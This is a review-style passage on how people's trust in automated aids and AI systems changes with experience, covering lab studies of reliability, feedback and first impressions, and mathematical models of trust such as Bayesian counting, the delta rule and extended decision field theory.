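Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, asked 21 people, most of them university students, to check drinking glasses in a simulated factory. Their only information about each glass was a warning lamp, which lit up to signal a fault or stayed dark. They passed the glass or sent it for examination, then saw its real condition, won or lost $100 of pretend money, and rated their trust in the lamp from 1 to 7. They checked 30 glasses with each of four lamp systems. The first was always right, and the other three, in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Participants knew that each set of 30 glasses came with a new system.

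Yu and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings so that their lowest of the session was 0 and their highest was 1. Trust in the perfect system reached 1 after 13 glasses. Trust in the other three began at about 0.6 and took 20 to 26 glasses to settle. It fell steadily for the 70% system but not for the 80% or 90% systems. Average trust over the last five glasses increased almost linearly with accuracy across the four systems (a correlation of 0.9996).

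That figure comes from only four averages, and it shows good resolution rather than good calibration. Rescaling gives the same range to someone whose ratings ran from 5 to 7 and someone whose ratings ran from 1 to 3, so the results can't show whether either trusted the lamps too much.

With the 70% system, people also began to go against the lamp as their trust fell. Their lower trust correctly reflected the lamp's record, but going against the lamp made their results worse because they had no other information. Someone who always followed the lamp would expect to get 21 of the 30 glasses right. Someone who followed it on 21 glasses and went against it on the other 9, chosen at random, would expect to get about 17 right (21 × 0.7 + 9 × 0.3 = 17.4).

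Yu et al. (2019) again found that people's trust differed at first but approached the system's accuracy with use. But averages hide differences between people. *Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues) reports two groups of users with different patterns of trust. Chung and Yang (2024) gave 130 people an automated threat detector for a simulated surveillance task and sorted them into three types by how their trust changed.

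### An aid that improves or gets worse

The reliability of real aids can change while people use them, for example when a program learns from new data. Researchers at the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University in Canada studied this in 2024. In their first experiment, 98 people judged online whether an image made of small squares contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the colours were in a 51 to 49 ratio and each image appeared for only 1.2 seconds. Before each image, an aid recommended an answer.

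Participants completed six blocks of 50 trials. For 53 participants, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%. Every ten trials, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they could trust the aid and that they were confident in their own ability. They were warned in the instructions that the aid's accuracy could vary, but they got no feedback after each trial on whether they or the aid had been right.

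Trust in the worsening aid rose slightly at first and then fell, later than the aid's reliability did. Trust in the improving aid fell through all 300 trials, even in the last block, when the aid made no mistakes. Yet this group's own answers became more accurate as their trust ratings fell, so they must have followed at least some of the aid's recommendations.

The researchers suspected that an aid that was right only 50% of the time at first, no better than a coin toss, had permanently lost people's trust. In a second experiment, they gave 49 new participants an aid that was right 70% of the time in the first block, 80% in the second, 90% in the third and 100% in the last three. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. But in the first block, these participants trusted the 70% aid less than the earlier group had trusted the 50% aid. The two groups were recruited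 separately and had average ages of about 25 and 21, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

#### Judging an aid without seeing the answers

Trust in the improving aid never recovered in the lab, plausibly because people learned early that its recommendations were worthless, stopped paying attention to them, and got no feedback that would have alerted them to the improvement.

Even attentive participants would have had trouble noticing it. Without feedback, a person can judge an aid only by how often it agrees with her. If the aid is right with probability *r*, she is right alone with probability *s*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

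*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)

because on a question with two answers they agree when both are right or both are wrong.

| Her own accuracy | Agreement with a 50% aid | Agreement with a 70% aid | Agreement with a 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 70% | 50% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 66% | 90% |

Someone who performs only slightly better than chance will agree with a useless aid almost as often as with a perfect one. Someone who is right 70% of the time will still disagree with a perfect aid on 30% of trials. If she believes she is usually right, she will conclude that the aid is often wrong.

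The table may also explain the lab's result on self-confidence. In both experiments, the aid's reliability influenced trust more when people were more confident in themselves. Confident participants may have felt better able to judge the aid, and they would have been if they were also more accurate. But a confident person who was inaccurate would misjudge the aid by blaming it for her own errors.

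In Lee and Moray's account, people weigh their trust in automation against their self-confidence. These results suggest that self-confidence also affects how trust forms. In a tracking task, Williams and colleagues (2023) similarly found that people who trusted the automation more were more likely to use it, but that this relationship was weaker among people with low self-confidence.

### Why errors count for more

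Yu and colleagues measured how far trust moved after runs of an automated system's errors or correct answers. On their scale from 0 to 1, one error lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row lowered it by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four correct answers in a row raised trust by only 0.20, slightly more than a single error lowered it, and a fifth added almost nothing.

Yu and colleagues conclude that each further error in a row lowers trust more than the one before. Their figures support this only for the third error, because the second lowered trust by 0.15, slightly less than the first did. Runs of three errors were also rare. If errors fell at random, each participant would have seen about one in the whole session, and three-quarters of these runs would have come from the 70% system.

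Even a perfectly logical person would react more strongly to an aid's errors than to its correct answers. Suppose she knows that an aid is either a good one, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She expects it to be right 75% of the time. If its first answer is correct, the chance that she has the good aid rises to 60%, and she now expects 78%. If its first answer is wrong, the chance falls to 20%, and she expects 66%. Her estimate falls by 9 points after an error but rises by only 3 after a correct answer. Because both aids are usually right, an error is stronger evidence of which one she has.

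So researchers can't conclude that people overreact to errors just because trust falls faster than it rises. They need to compare people's ratings with a standard like the one above. Biswas and colleagues made such a comparison in their study of delegation to AI and found that people's beliefs moved only about half as far as an ideal reasoner's.

#### Smaller changes with experience

Yu and colleagues also report that errors reduced trust less as people became more familiar with a system. They measured familiarity by the number of glasses a person had already checked with it, which never exceeded 30. The effect of correct answers on trust grew over the first nine glasses or so, was largest from about the 10th to the 18th, and then shrank, although the difference between the first two periods could be due to chance.

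If a person's trust follows a running average of an aid's record, each new result will change it less as trials accumulate. If the aid is right four times and then wrong, its record drops from 100% to 80%, but if it is right 24 times and then wrong, its record drops only to 96%. A person whose trust hardly moves after the late error is therefore being sensible, provided that the aid itself hasn't changed. If the 25th answer is wrong because a sensor has just broken, the earlier 24 are a poor guide to the next one, and a person whose trust stays steady will overtrust the aid.

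#### Errors that somebody corrects

An error can reduce trust even when it does no harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a semester's courses with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. Some versions also included an AI assistant, which either joined when the adviser called on it or monitored the conversation automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

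People who had seen the adviser make a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. Seeing the AI catch the mistake did not increase trust in the AI, possibly because participants expected a checking tool to do so. The study is only indirect evidence about how people treat a machine's own errors, because a person made the mistakes and each participant saw only one consultation.

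### First impressions

The Dalhousie experiments suggest that low initial reliability does lasting damage to trust, and other work is consistent with this. Lee and See cite Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998), who found that people trusted and used automation less when its reliability started low, even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and rose.

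*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough test of whether the order of right and wrong advice matters. In the study, 201 people searched for housing on a website in three sessions, two days apart, with two searches per session. In each search, they earned £0.25 for finding the one house among 12 that met all of a fictional client's requirements. They could go through the houses themselves or ask the system for a suggestion, which they could check against the requirements before submitting it. The system's advice was right or wrong for a whole session, so there were eight possible orders over the three sessions. Tolmeijer and colleagues assigned about 25 people to each.

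People who got good advice in all three sessions trusted the system more than those who got good advice in two. Among people who got good advice in only one session, those who got it first gave higher average trust ratings across the three sessions than those who got it last. Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter.

Averaging over sessions makes this evidence look stronger than it is. If people's trust simply equalled the system's record so far, with no extra weight on the early trials, their ratings would be as follows.

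| Order of advice | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, wrong | 100% | 50% | 33% | 61% |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 0% | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0% | 0% | 33% | 11% |

All three groups finish with the same record and the same trust, but their average trust ratings differ greatly because a good first session raises every later rating. Comparing only the final ratings would be a fairer test.

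Among people who had two good sessions and one bad one, average trust didn't differ significantly between the three possible orders. If trust were a running record of the system's performance, it would have been higher on average for those who had both good sessions first. When the first session's advice was wrong and the rest was right, trust rose from each session to the next. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that people may have forgiven the early mistakes because the system seemed to be learning.

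#### When recent results matter more

Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) found that people give great weight to an automated aid's most recent performance when judging its reliability. Their 240 participants classified ships on a map, saw an automated recommendation and then learned the correct answer. After each ship, they estimated the chance that the aid would be right about the next one. In the first of three experiments, the aid was right about 90% of the first 40 ships for one group and 60% for the other, then 75% for both. In the other two, reliability changed more sharply, for instance from 90% to 30% and back.

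On average, the estimates moved toward the aid's real reliability but never fully caught up with it. The aid's latest answer had a large effect on them. Participants in the Dalhousie study, by contrast, still distrusted an aid that had been perfect for 50 trials.

Feedback may account for the difference. Hutchinson and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer every time, and Tolmeijer and colleagues' participants could check a suggestion against the list of requirements. The Dalhousie participants had neither form of feedback. When people can see that an aid has improved, a bad start may matter much less. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and in how they asked about trust, so testing this explanation would require having the same people do the same task with and without feedback.

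### Thresholds

Several researchers have looked for a level of reliability below which trust collapses. Lee and See report estimates of 90% from Moray and colleagues (2000), 70% from Kantowitz and colleagues' driving study and 60% from Fox (1996). Yu and colleagues place the level between 70% and 80%, because trust declined with their 70% system but not with their 80% one. Wickens and Dixon (2007) give a threshold of about 70%, but theirs concerns whether an aid improves its user's performance, not trust.

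Some of the disagreement about the threshold comes from which reliability levels researchers tested. Kantowitz and colleagues tested 43%, 71% and 100%, so their experiment couldn't have found a threshold of 60% or 80%. Yu and colleagues tested 70% but no other level below 80%.

People also expect different levels of reliability. In the example of the good and poor aids, the person expects 75% reliability, and her trust falls 9 points after an error and rises 3 after a correct answer. An aid that is right three times out of four therefore leaves her trust about where it began (3 × 3 − 9 = 0), while an 80% aid will tend to raise it and a 70% aid to lower it. An experimenter would see a threshold at 75%, but that is only the reliability she expected. Someone who expects 90% will lose trust in an aid that is right 85% of the time. Yu and colleagues' participants always began with a perfect system,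 which may have raised their expectations of the next three.

An aid's usefulness depends on how well the user can do without it, not on whether it meets their expectations. In the glass factory, participants could see only the lamp, so the 70% system was well worth following, but they still lost trust in it. A radiologist who is right 95% of the time might gain little from an aid that is right 80% of the time, even if it beat her expectations, unless it catches the cases she misses.

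The consequences of errors matter too. A weather app that is right four days out of five is good enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but few people would use a parachute that opened four times out of five. Lee and See conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust, because trust depends on when failures happen, what their consequences are and whether people expected them.

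### Errors that do the most damage

Two aids with the same reliability can deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose both are right about 80% of glasses, but one makes its errors at random and the other is always wrong about green glass, which makes up 20% of the total. A user who notices the pattern can reverse the second aid's answer whenever the glass is green and get every glass right, but she can't correct the first aid's errors. Pump operators cope better with a constant fault than with a small, unpredictable one for the same reason.

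Lee and See cite Riley (1994), who found that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Lee and See also point out that operators can lose trust in automation that is working well if it does something they didn't expect. An aid that is wrong 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, because a user who knows this can do the opposite. Yu and colleagues allow for this by counting people who consistently reverse an aid's answers as relying on it.

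People also lose more trust in an aid when it fails at something they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an automated aid for finding targets on a screen. Some aids missed easy targets, and others missed only difficult ones. People who had seen the easy misses trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help.

Their inference would be reasonable about another person, since someone who can't add will probably struggle with algebra. But machines needn't have the same pattern of strengths. A program may fail to recognise a tilted picture that any child would recognise and still detect faint signals that no person could see. Without feedback, a user can catch an aid's mistakes only on questions she can answer herself, so she will mostly notice its errors on easy questions, and these may not represent the rest.

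### Algorithm aversion and practice

If a single error reduces trust so much, people may give up on machines that perform better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this algorithm aversion. In their studies, people chose whether to tie a bonus to the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

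This finding doesn't necessarily mean that familiarity drives people away from good machines. The participants saw a set of forecasts and then made a choice, whereas someone who works with an aid keeps seeing its successes after its errors. In the glass factory, people lost trust whenever the 80% and 90% systems made mistakes, but their trust in these systems didn't decline over the 30 glasses.

The housing study provides some of the best evidence that practice can increase reliance on a good aid. Among people whose system was always right, 35% of those who asked for a suggestion in the first search submitted it, compared with 89% in the sixth. In the group whose system was wrong in the first session and correct after that, about half the participants kept asking for suggestions in the second session, so they could see that the system had improved. By the last search, 69% were asking.

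Practice with an aid can correct people's views of it only while they are still using it. When the advice was wrong in every session, the share of participants who asked for it fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. Those who stopped had good reason to, but if the system had improved in a fourth session, most of the group would have missed it. Even when the advice was perfect, about three in ten didn't ask for a suggestion in the last search.

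### What people are told and what they see

People usually hear something about how well an aid works before they use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of this briefing from the effect of the cases people then saw. They showed 15 pictures of skin lesions to each of 418 people in the UK. Each picture came with an AI system's estimate of the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how far to rely on that estimate, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. For each picture, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy from 0 to 100. Those with the best estimates earned a bonus.

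The briefings came in five versions. One included no examples, and three showed confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. Participants then saw one of five sets of pictures, which differed in how often the AI was right.

The examples made little difference, whether they were good or bad. Only the warning about altered pictures had a fairly consistent effect compared with the briefing without examples, and this effect appeared in ratings of individual pictures but not in a general questionnaire about trust in the system. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

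Ventura and colleagues conclude that what people saw mattered more than what they were told. In their analysis of calibration, the set of pictures explained about 31% of the variation and the briefing about 3%. But they measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on the set that person saw, which exaggerates the effect of the pictures. If everyone rated every prediction 70 without looking, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right 90% of the time would be 20 points off. The set of pictures would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though it had not affected anyone's ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the pictures explained about 6% of the variation and the briefing added about 5%, so the two had similar effects.

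Participants also never learned whether a lesion really was melanoma. They saw the AI's predictions and scores but not its record, so fifteen cases gave them little basis for improving their calibration. The study is better evidence that people don't learn how accurate an AI system is by using it unless they also find out the correct answers. Not finding out is realistic for someone who uses a skin-checking app at home.

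### Missing the failures of reliable machines

In the experiments so far, errors were frequent and the aid was the centre of attention. When automation works well and people have other things to do, they may trust it too much and stop checking it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks missed many of its failures. People did worse when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

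Lee and See compare this with an earlier study by Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in which participants whose only task was monitoring caught almost every failure. The poor monitoring in the later experiment might have been due to participants' inexperience or the unrealistically high failure rate, so researchers repeated it with experienced pilots and with rare failures, and got the same result. This is one of the few cases in this literature where people with long experience did no better than beginners.

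Overtrust is one explanation, but people may also be dividing their time sensibly, as Moray (2003) argued. Suppose that checking a gauge takes 2 seconds and that missing a failure leads to 10 minutes of repairs. If one reading in 100 shows a failure, skipping a check adds an average of 6 seconds of repairs, so the operator should check. If one reading in 1,000 does, skipping adds only 0.6 seconds, and she should spend the time on something else. She will then miss some failures, but her trust may be perfectly calibrated. To call it overtrust, researchers have to show that she checked less often than the failure rate and the time needed for checks and repairs justified.

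A short period of manual work can restore attention. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), participants supervised an automated system that monitored the engines while they steered and managed fuel. One group had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes partway through. Afterwards, they detected far more of the automation's failures than participants whose automation stayed on throughout.

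### What minutes of exposure can show

These experiments usually give participants less than an hour to become familiar with an aid. Yu and colleagues' session took 45 minutes, and some participants found 30 glasses per system too many. Ventura and colleagues' participants took about 34 minutes on average, including the briefing and questionnaires. The housing study lasted a week, but each person did only six searches.

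Thirty trials are enough to learn whether an aid is good or bad, but not whether it is good or excellent. An aid that is right 90% of the time has only a 4% chance of getting 30 answers right in a row, so after a perfect run a user can fairly conclude that the aid is better than that. But an aid that is right 99% of the time would produce the same run 74% of the time, and one that is right 99.9% of the time would do so 97% of the time. The user can't tell these two apart, although the first fails ten times as often. Autopilots and lane-keeping systems have to be at least this reliable, and their users may learn little about the failures that matter most from a month of trouble-free use.

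The stakes were also low, as in the simulated plants. With real losses, people might give errors more weight, or they might check more carefully and so judge the aid better.

Laboratory participants also can't switch off the aid. In the glass factory and the ship task, they saw its next answer whether they trusted it or not, so they kept collecting evidence about machines they might have abandoned at home. In the glass factory, trust in the aid began to settle at the 20th trial, which someone who deletes an app after two bad suggestions would never reach. Laboratory experiments can show how trust would change if people kept using an aid, but finding out how many would keep using it requires studies of machines that people are free to switch off.

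## Mathematical models of how trust changes

To judge whether people's trust changes too much or too little, researchers usually compare it with that of a Bayesian learner, an imaginary person who starts with an expectation and revises it by the rules of probability after each result. Other models try to describe how real people's trust changes, and one includes what happens when people stop using a machine and so stop seeing its results.

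### A learner who counts

Suppose the pump operator wants to estimate the chance that the automatic controller will hold a good speed on the next batch. She can't know this chance exactly, so she considers some values more likely than others. A beta distribution is a convenient curve for describing such a belief. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of past successes and failures. The learner's trust is the mean of the curve:

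trust = α / (α + β)

She adds 1 to α after every success and 1 to β after every failure. This update follows from probability theory if the controller's chance of success never changes and one batch doesn't affect the next.

The starting counts represent what the operator believed beforehand. If she starts with 8 successes and 2 failures, her trust is 0.80. If the controller then succeeds on 6 of the next 10 batches, she has 14 successes and 6 failures, and her trust falls to 0.70. A colleague who starts with 80 successes and 20 failures also has a trust of 0.80, but the same ten batches lower it only to 86/110, or 0.78. Neither has made a mistake. The colleague's trust changes less because her earlier beliefs count as much as 100 batches, while the operator's count as much as 10.

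Starting counts needn't come from real experience. In the experiment on delegating questions to an AI assistant, Biswas and colleagues measured people's general readiness to trust automation on a five-point scale. Before seeing the AI answer anything, people who scored one point higher expected it to be right about 8 percentage points more often.

To measure how firmly people held their expectations, Biswas and colleagues also asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. For a counting learner, the gap between the two replies is 1 / (α + β + 1). The operator with 8 successes and 2 failures would reply 81.8% and 72.7%, a gap of one eleventh. Her colleague would reply 80.2% and 79.2%, a gap of about one hundredth.

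The replies let the researchers calculate how far each person's belief should move after each answer:

change in trust = (outcome − current trust) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *n*₀ is the sum of the starting counts, and *t* is the number of outcomes so far, including the latest. People changed their belief only half as far as an ideal reasoner would, which means they reacted to real answers about half as strongly as their own replies implied. Many replies were unusable, for instance because they put belief higher after a wrong answer than after a right one. But the strictest analysis, with 3,430 changes of belief, gave nearly the same result as looser ones with up to 6,560.

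Ratings that move half a step on average can follow different patterns. One person might move halfway after every answer, while another leaves her rating unchanged after half of the answers and moves the full distance after the rest. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) compares models of belief change to separate this second pattern, inertia, from gradual learning, using 7,200 trials in which 240 people did the same three kinds of task.

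### When the machine changes

Large counts keep trust stable, which is appropriate while the machine stays the same, but a software update can make the old record misleading. Suppose a new version of the controller holds a good speed on only half of the batches, and the operator and her colleague both start from a trust of 0.80. On average, the operator's trust will fall to 0.60 after 20 batches, and her colleague's after 200. The colleague's long record kept her from overreacting to a few unlucky batches, but now it makes her overtrust the controller for much longer. It would also make her slow to notice an improvement.

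If she knows about the update, she can keep her estimate but be less certain of it, for example by treating 80 successes and 20 failures as 8 and 2. How far to cut the counts depends on how similar the two versions are. A new colour scheme on the display doesn't justify any cut, but a rewritten control algorithm might justify discarding most of the counts.

Many users don't seem to make this adjustment on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust in a system even when an update made it perform worse. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that simply notifying users of an update can help repair trust after failures. Without a notice, people have to detect the change from the system's behaviour. Earlier work reviewed in *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) found that people can detect subtle changes, but mainly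 in controlled settings where they also see explanations of the system's answers.

An update that improves a machine can still worsen its users' results. If an update corrects the aid that was always wrong about green glass, a user who still reverses its answers about green glass will now get them all wrong. A model that only counts the aid's overall successes and failures can't represent this problem, because it doesn't track the user's knowledge of where the aid fails, which is now out of date.

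### The delta rule

Someone who expects machines to change could give recent results more weight. The simplest way to do this is the delta rule, under which trust moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each new outcome:

new trust = old trust + *k* × (outcome − old trust)

If *k* is 0.1 and trust is 0.80, a failure lowers trust to 0.72 and a success raises it to 0.82. The update rule is the counting learner's equation with the constant *k* in place of 1 / (*n*₀ + *t*), so each outcome moves trust the same fraction of the way toward it, however much experience has accumulated.

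A counting learner gives the first batch as much weight as the latest. Under the delta rule with *k* = 0.1, each new outcome reduces the weight of everything before it by a tenth, so the last ten outcomes determine about 65% of trust and the last 50 determine more than 99%. The table compares learners who all start with a trust of 0.80. The last column gives the average number of batches before trust falls to 0.60 if the controller's success rate drops from 80% to 50%.

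| Learner | Fall in trust after one failure | Batches until trust reaches 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with a record of 10 | 0.07 | 20 |
| Counting, with a record of 100 | 0.008 | 200 |
| Counting, with a record of 1,000 | 0.0008 | 2,000 |
| Delta rule, *k* = 0.1 | 0.08 | 11 |
| Delta rule, *k* = 0.01 | 0.008 | 110 |

Under the delta rule, trust adapts as quickly after ten years of use as after one week, but it never settles. If the controller keeps succeeding 80% of the time, a user's trust with *k* = 0.1 will typically be about 9 points away from 80%. With *k* = 0.01 it will typically be only about 3 points away, but her trust will respond slowly if the controller's success rate changes. The best value of *k* depends on how often the machine's success rate changes, which users rarely know.

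People show signs of both kinds of learning. In the glass factory, errors reduced trust less as people became familiar with a system, as they would for a counting learner. In the ship classification task, the aid's latest answer had a large effect, as the delta rule implies. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Akash and colleagues that mixes old and new evidence. In this model, trust depends on the latest experience, a running average of past trust, and a fixed expectation that the person started with. After one bad experience, the average and the expectation can keep trust from falling far. But researchers have to keep asking people whether they trust the machine, so they can't use the model to predict trust from behaviour alone.

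### Giving failures more weight

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, changed the counting learner so that α grows by a weight *w*ₛ after a success and β grows by a different weight *w*𝒻 after a failure. The weights differ from person to person.

Someone who judges a system by counting its successes and failures, with equal weight on each, already reacts more to failures when her trust is high. A larger weight on failures therefore represents a stronger reaction than the evidence justifies. Guo and Yang found that most of the people they studied gave failures a larger weight.

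The extra weight has a lasting effect. If the machine succeeds with probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

*r* *w*ₛ / (*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*𝒻)

With equal weights, this is *r*. In one illustration, Guo and Yang set the weight of a success at 20 and that of a failure at 50. A person with these weights would end up with a trust of 0.48 in a machine that is right 70% of the time, 0.62 in one that is right 80% of the time and 0.78 in one that is right 90% of the time. She would easily tell the three machines apart, but if her trust stands for the success rate she expects, she would underrate them all. More practice would make her trust steadier but no closer to the machines' actual success rates.

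#### How well the model predicted ratings

Guo and Yang tested their model on an existing set of trust ratings from 39 people, who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, alerted them to possible threats. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

The researchers tested the model on each person in turn. They used the other 38 people's ratings to find typical starting counts and weights. The model then adjusted these using the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error (root mean square) was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model by Xu and Dudek that normally infers people's trust in a robot partly from when they step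 in to correct it.

OPTIMo was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' record of successes and failures. They also didn't compare their model with the guess that a person's next rating will equal her last known one, which might do well once trust has settled. More frequent ratings reduced their model's error, which was 0.085 when people reported their trust on every 25th trial and 0.059 when they reported it on every second trial.

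Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust responded to the drones' performance and then stabilised. "Oscillators" had trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" had low trust throughout. Because the researchers sorted people using the model's prediction error, "Bayesian" here means mainly that the model fits a person well. Such a person may not weigh the evidence correctly, since the model allows her to count a failure several times as heavily as a success.

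*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) reports 70% accuracy in predicting a person's trust dynamics type from personal characteristics. How useful this is depends on how common each type is. If 65% of people belonged to one type, always guessing that type would be almost as accurate.

Guo and Yang's model assumes that the machine's ability stays constant, so after a long record, trust responds to an update as slowly as the counting learner's does. The model also assumes that people learn immediately whether the machine succeeded.

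#### When the machine's record isn't enough

In the counting learner and the delta rule, trust depends only on whether the machine was right. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked whether other things matter. They had 75 people study 150 pictures and then pick the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, participants made a choice, saw an automated aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid.

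Correct advice raised trust more when the participant's own first choice had been wrong. Simply counting correct and incorrect advice would not predict this, but the result makes sense if trust is an expectation of help, because an aid helps more by correcting a mistake than by repeating what the person already knew.

Wrong advice lowered trust more when the final choice was also wrong. This larger drop is harder to justify, because the advice was equally bad whether or not the participant followed it. However, participants chose whether to follow the advice, and those who did may have already trusted the aid more and so had more trust to lose.

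### Extended decision field theory

The models described so far assume that people still see the machine's results whatever they decide, but a pump operator stops seeing them when she switches to manual control. Gao and Lee (2006) accounted for this loss of information in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. Their model extends decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend (1993) developed to describe how people make decisions under uncertainty.

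#### How a preference builds up

In decision field theory, a person deciding between two options thinks about one possible event at a time. Gao and Lee give an example with invented payoffs. If the automation has a fault, automatic control yields −500 and manual control yields +200, so manual control looks better by 700 when the operator thinks about that event. If a fault affects manual control, automatic control yields +500 and manual control yields −200, so automatic control looks better by 700 when she thinks about that event instead.

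The operator's attention moves back and forth, and each thought adds to her preference for one option or the other. If she gives 60% of her attention to faults in manual control and 40% to faults in the automation, automatic control gains an average of 140 per thought (0.6 × 700 − 0.4 × 700). She chooses automatic control once her preference for it passes a threshold. The threshold is higher for important or risky decisions, so people deliberate longer over them.

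#### From one decision to many

Decision field theory describes a single choice. An operator chooses again and again, and each choice affects what she learns before the next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs about how capable the automation and the operator are. When she can see how the controller is doing, her belief about it moves toward the truth:

new belief = old belief + (actual capability − old belief) / *b*₁

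When she can't see it, her belief drifts back toward the one she started with:

new belief = old belief + (starting belief − old belief) / *b*₀

A clear display has a small *b*₁, so her belief catches up quickly. Her trust then follows her belief, with some random variation:

new trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × new belief + random variation

Gao and Lee describe this kind of equation as a simple form of delta learning. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about her own ability in the same way. Her preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence, as in Lee and Moray's account. She switches to automatic control when this preference rises above a threshold θ and to manual control when it falls below −θ. Between the two thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

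Suppose a controller's capability is 1.00 when it works and 0.20 during a fault, and the operator rates her own ability at a constant 0.70. The table uses values that Gao and Lee chose for their simulations (*b*₁ = 2, *b*₀ = 50, *s* = 0.5 and θ = 0.27) and leaves out the random variation. The fault lasts from step 1 to step 4.

| Step | Controller | Trust if she always sees how it is doing | Mode | Trust if she sees this only while using it | Mode |
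|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | works | 1.00 | automatic | 1.00 | automatic |
| 2 | faulty | 0.60 | automatic | 0.60 | automatic |
| 4 | faulty | 0.35 | manual | 0.35 | manual |
| 6 | works | 0.65 | manual | 0.29 | manual |
| 8 | works | 0.87 | manual | 0.30 | manual |
| 11 | works | 0.97 | automatic | 0.34 | manual |

At step 2, her trust is already below her self-confidence, but the difference is too small to make her switch. At step 4, she switches to manual control. If she can still see how the controller is doing, she returns to it seven steps after the repair. If she can't, she gets no evidence of the repair while controlling by hand, so her trust stays low.

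Her trust can still recover, because the bad impression slowly fades. In this example, she would switch back about 160 steps after the repair, without having seen anything new. If her starting belief had been 0.95 instead of 1.00, fading alone would never have raised her trust far enough above her self-confidence to make her switch. She could still switch because of random variation or because she decided to try the controller out of curiosity.

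#### Small differences at the start

The model reproduces how, as Lee and See describe, operators who begin almost alike can drift apart. Suppose two operators run the pump equally well by hand and both rate their own ability at 0.70. The controller's capability is 0.90, but one operator initially estimates it at 0.75 and the other at 0.65. If each starts in the mode she slightly prefers, the first sees the controller work, and her trust rises toward 0.90. The second runs the pump by hand, and her trust stays at 0.65. The gap between them grows from 0.10 toward 0.25, although both follow the same equations.

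The result would be different if the plant always started on automatic. The second operator's preference would be −0.05, too weak to make her switch, so she too would see the controller work and come to trust it. A default setting could matter more than the difference in the operators' initial trust.

### What was fitted and what was simulated

Gao and Lee compared their model with data from an experiment by See (2002), in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant over three days. Half heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard unrelated noise. Faults affected the automatic controls at some times and manual control at others.

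Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of the trials and looked at how many spent each proportion of a trial on automatic control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four experimental conditions. Its trust ratings also rose and fell with the participants' (correlations of 0.73 to 0.90), while the match for self-confidence was less consistent (0.47 to 0.86). But Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit these same data, so the results show that the model can reproduce this experiment but not whether it would predict another. They call for tests on data from a wider range of tasks.

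They also changed one setting at a time to see how each affected the fit. The threshold was essential. Participants tended to spend a whole trial in one mode, but without a threshold the simulated operators switched constantly, and the variance the model explained fell from 79% to 6%. With a very high threshold, the simulated operators never changed their first choice, and the model explained 4%. Inertia in trust mattered much less. The model still explained 77% of the variance when trust followed belief immediately, perhaps because the threshold and the gradual change in belief already slowed the operators' reactions.

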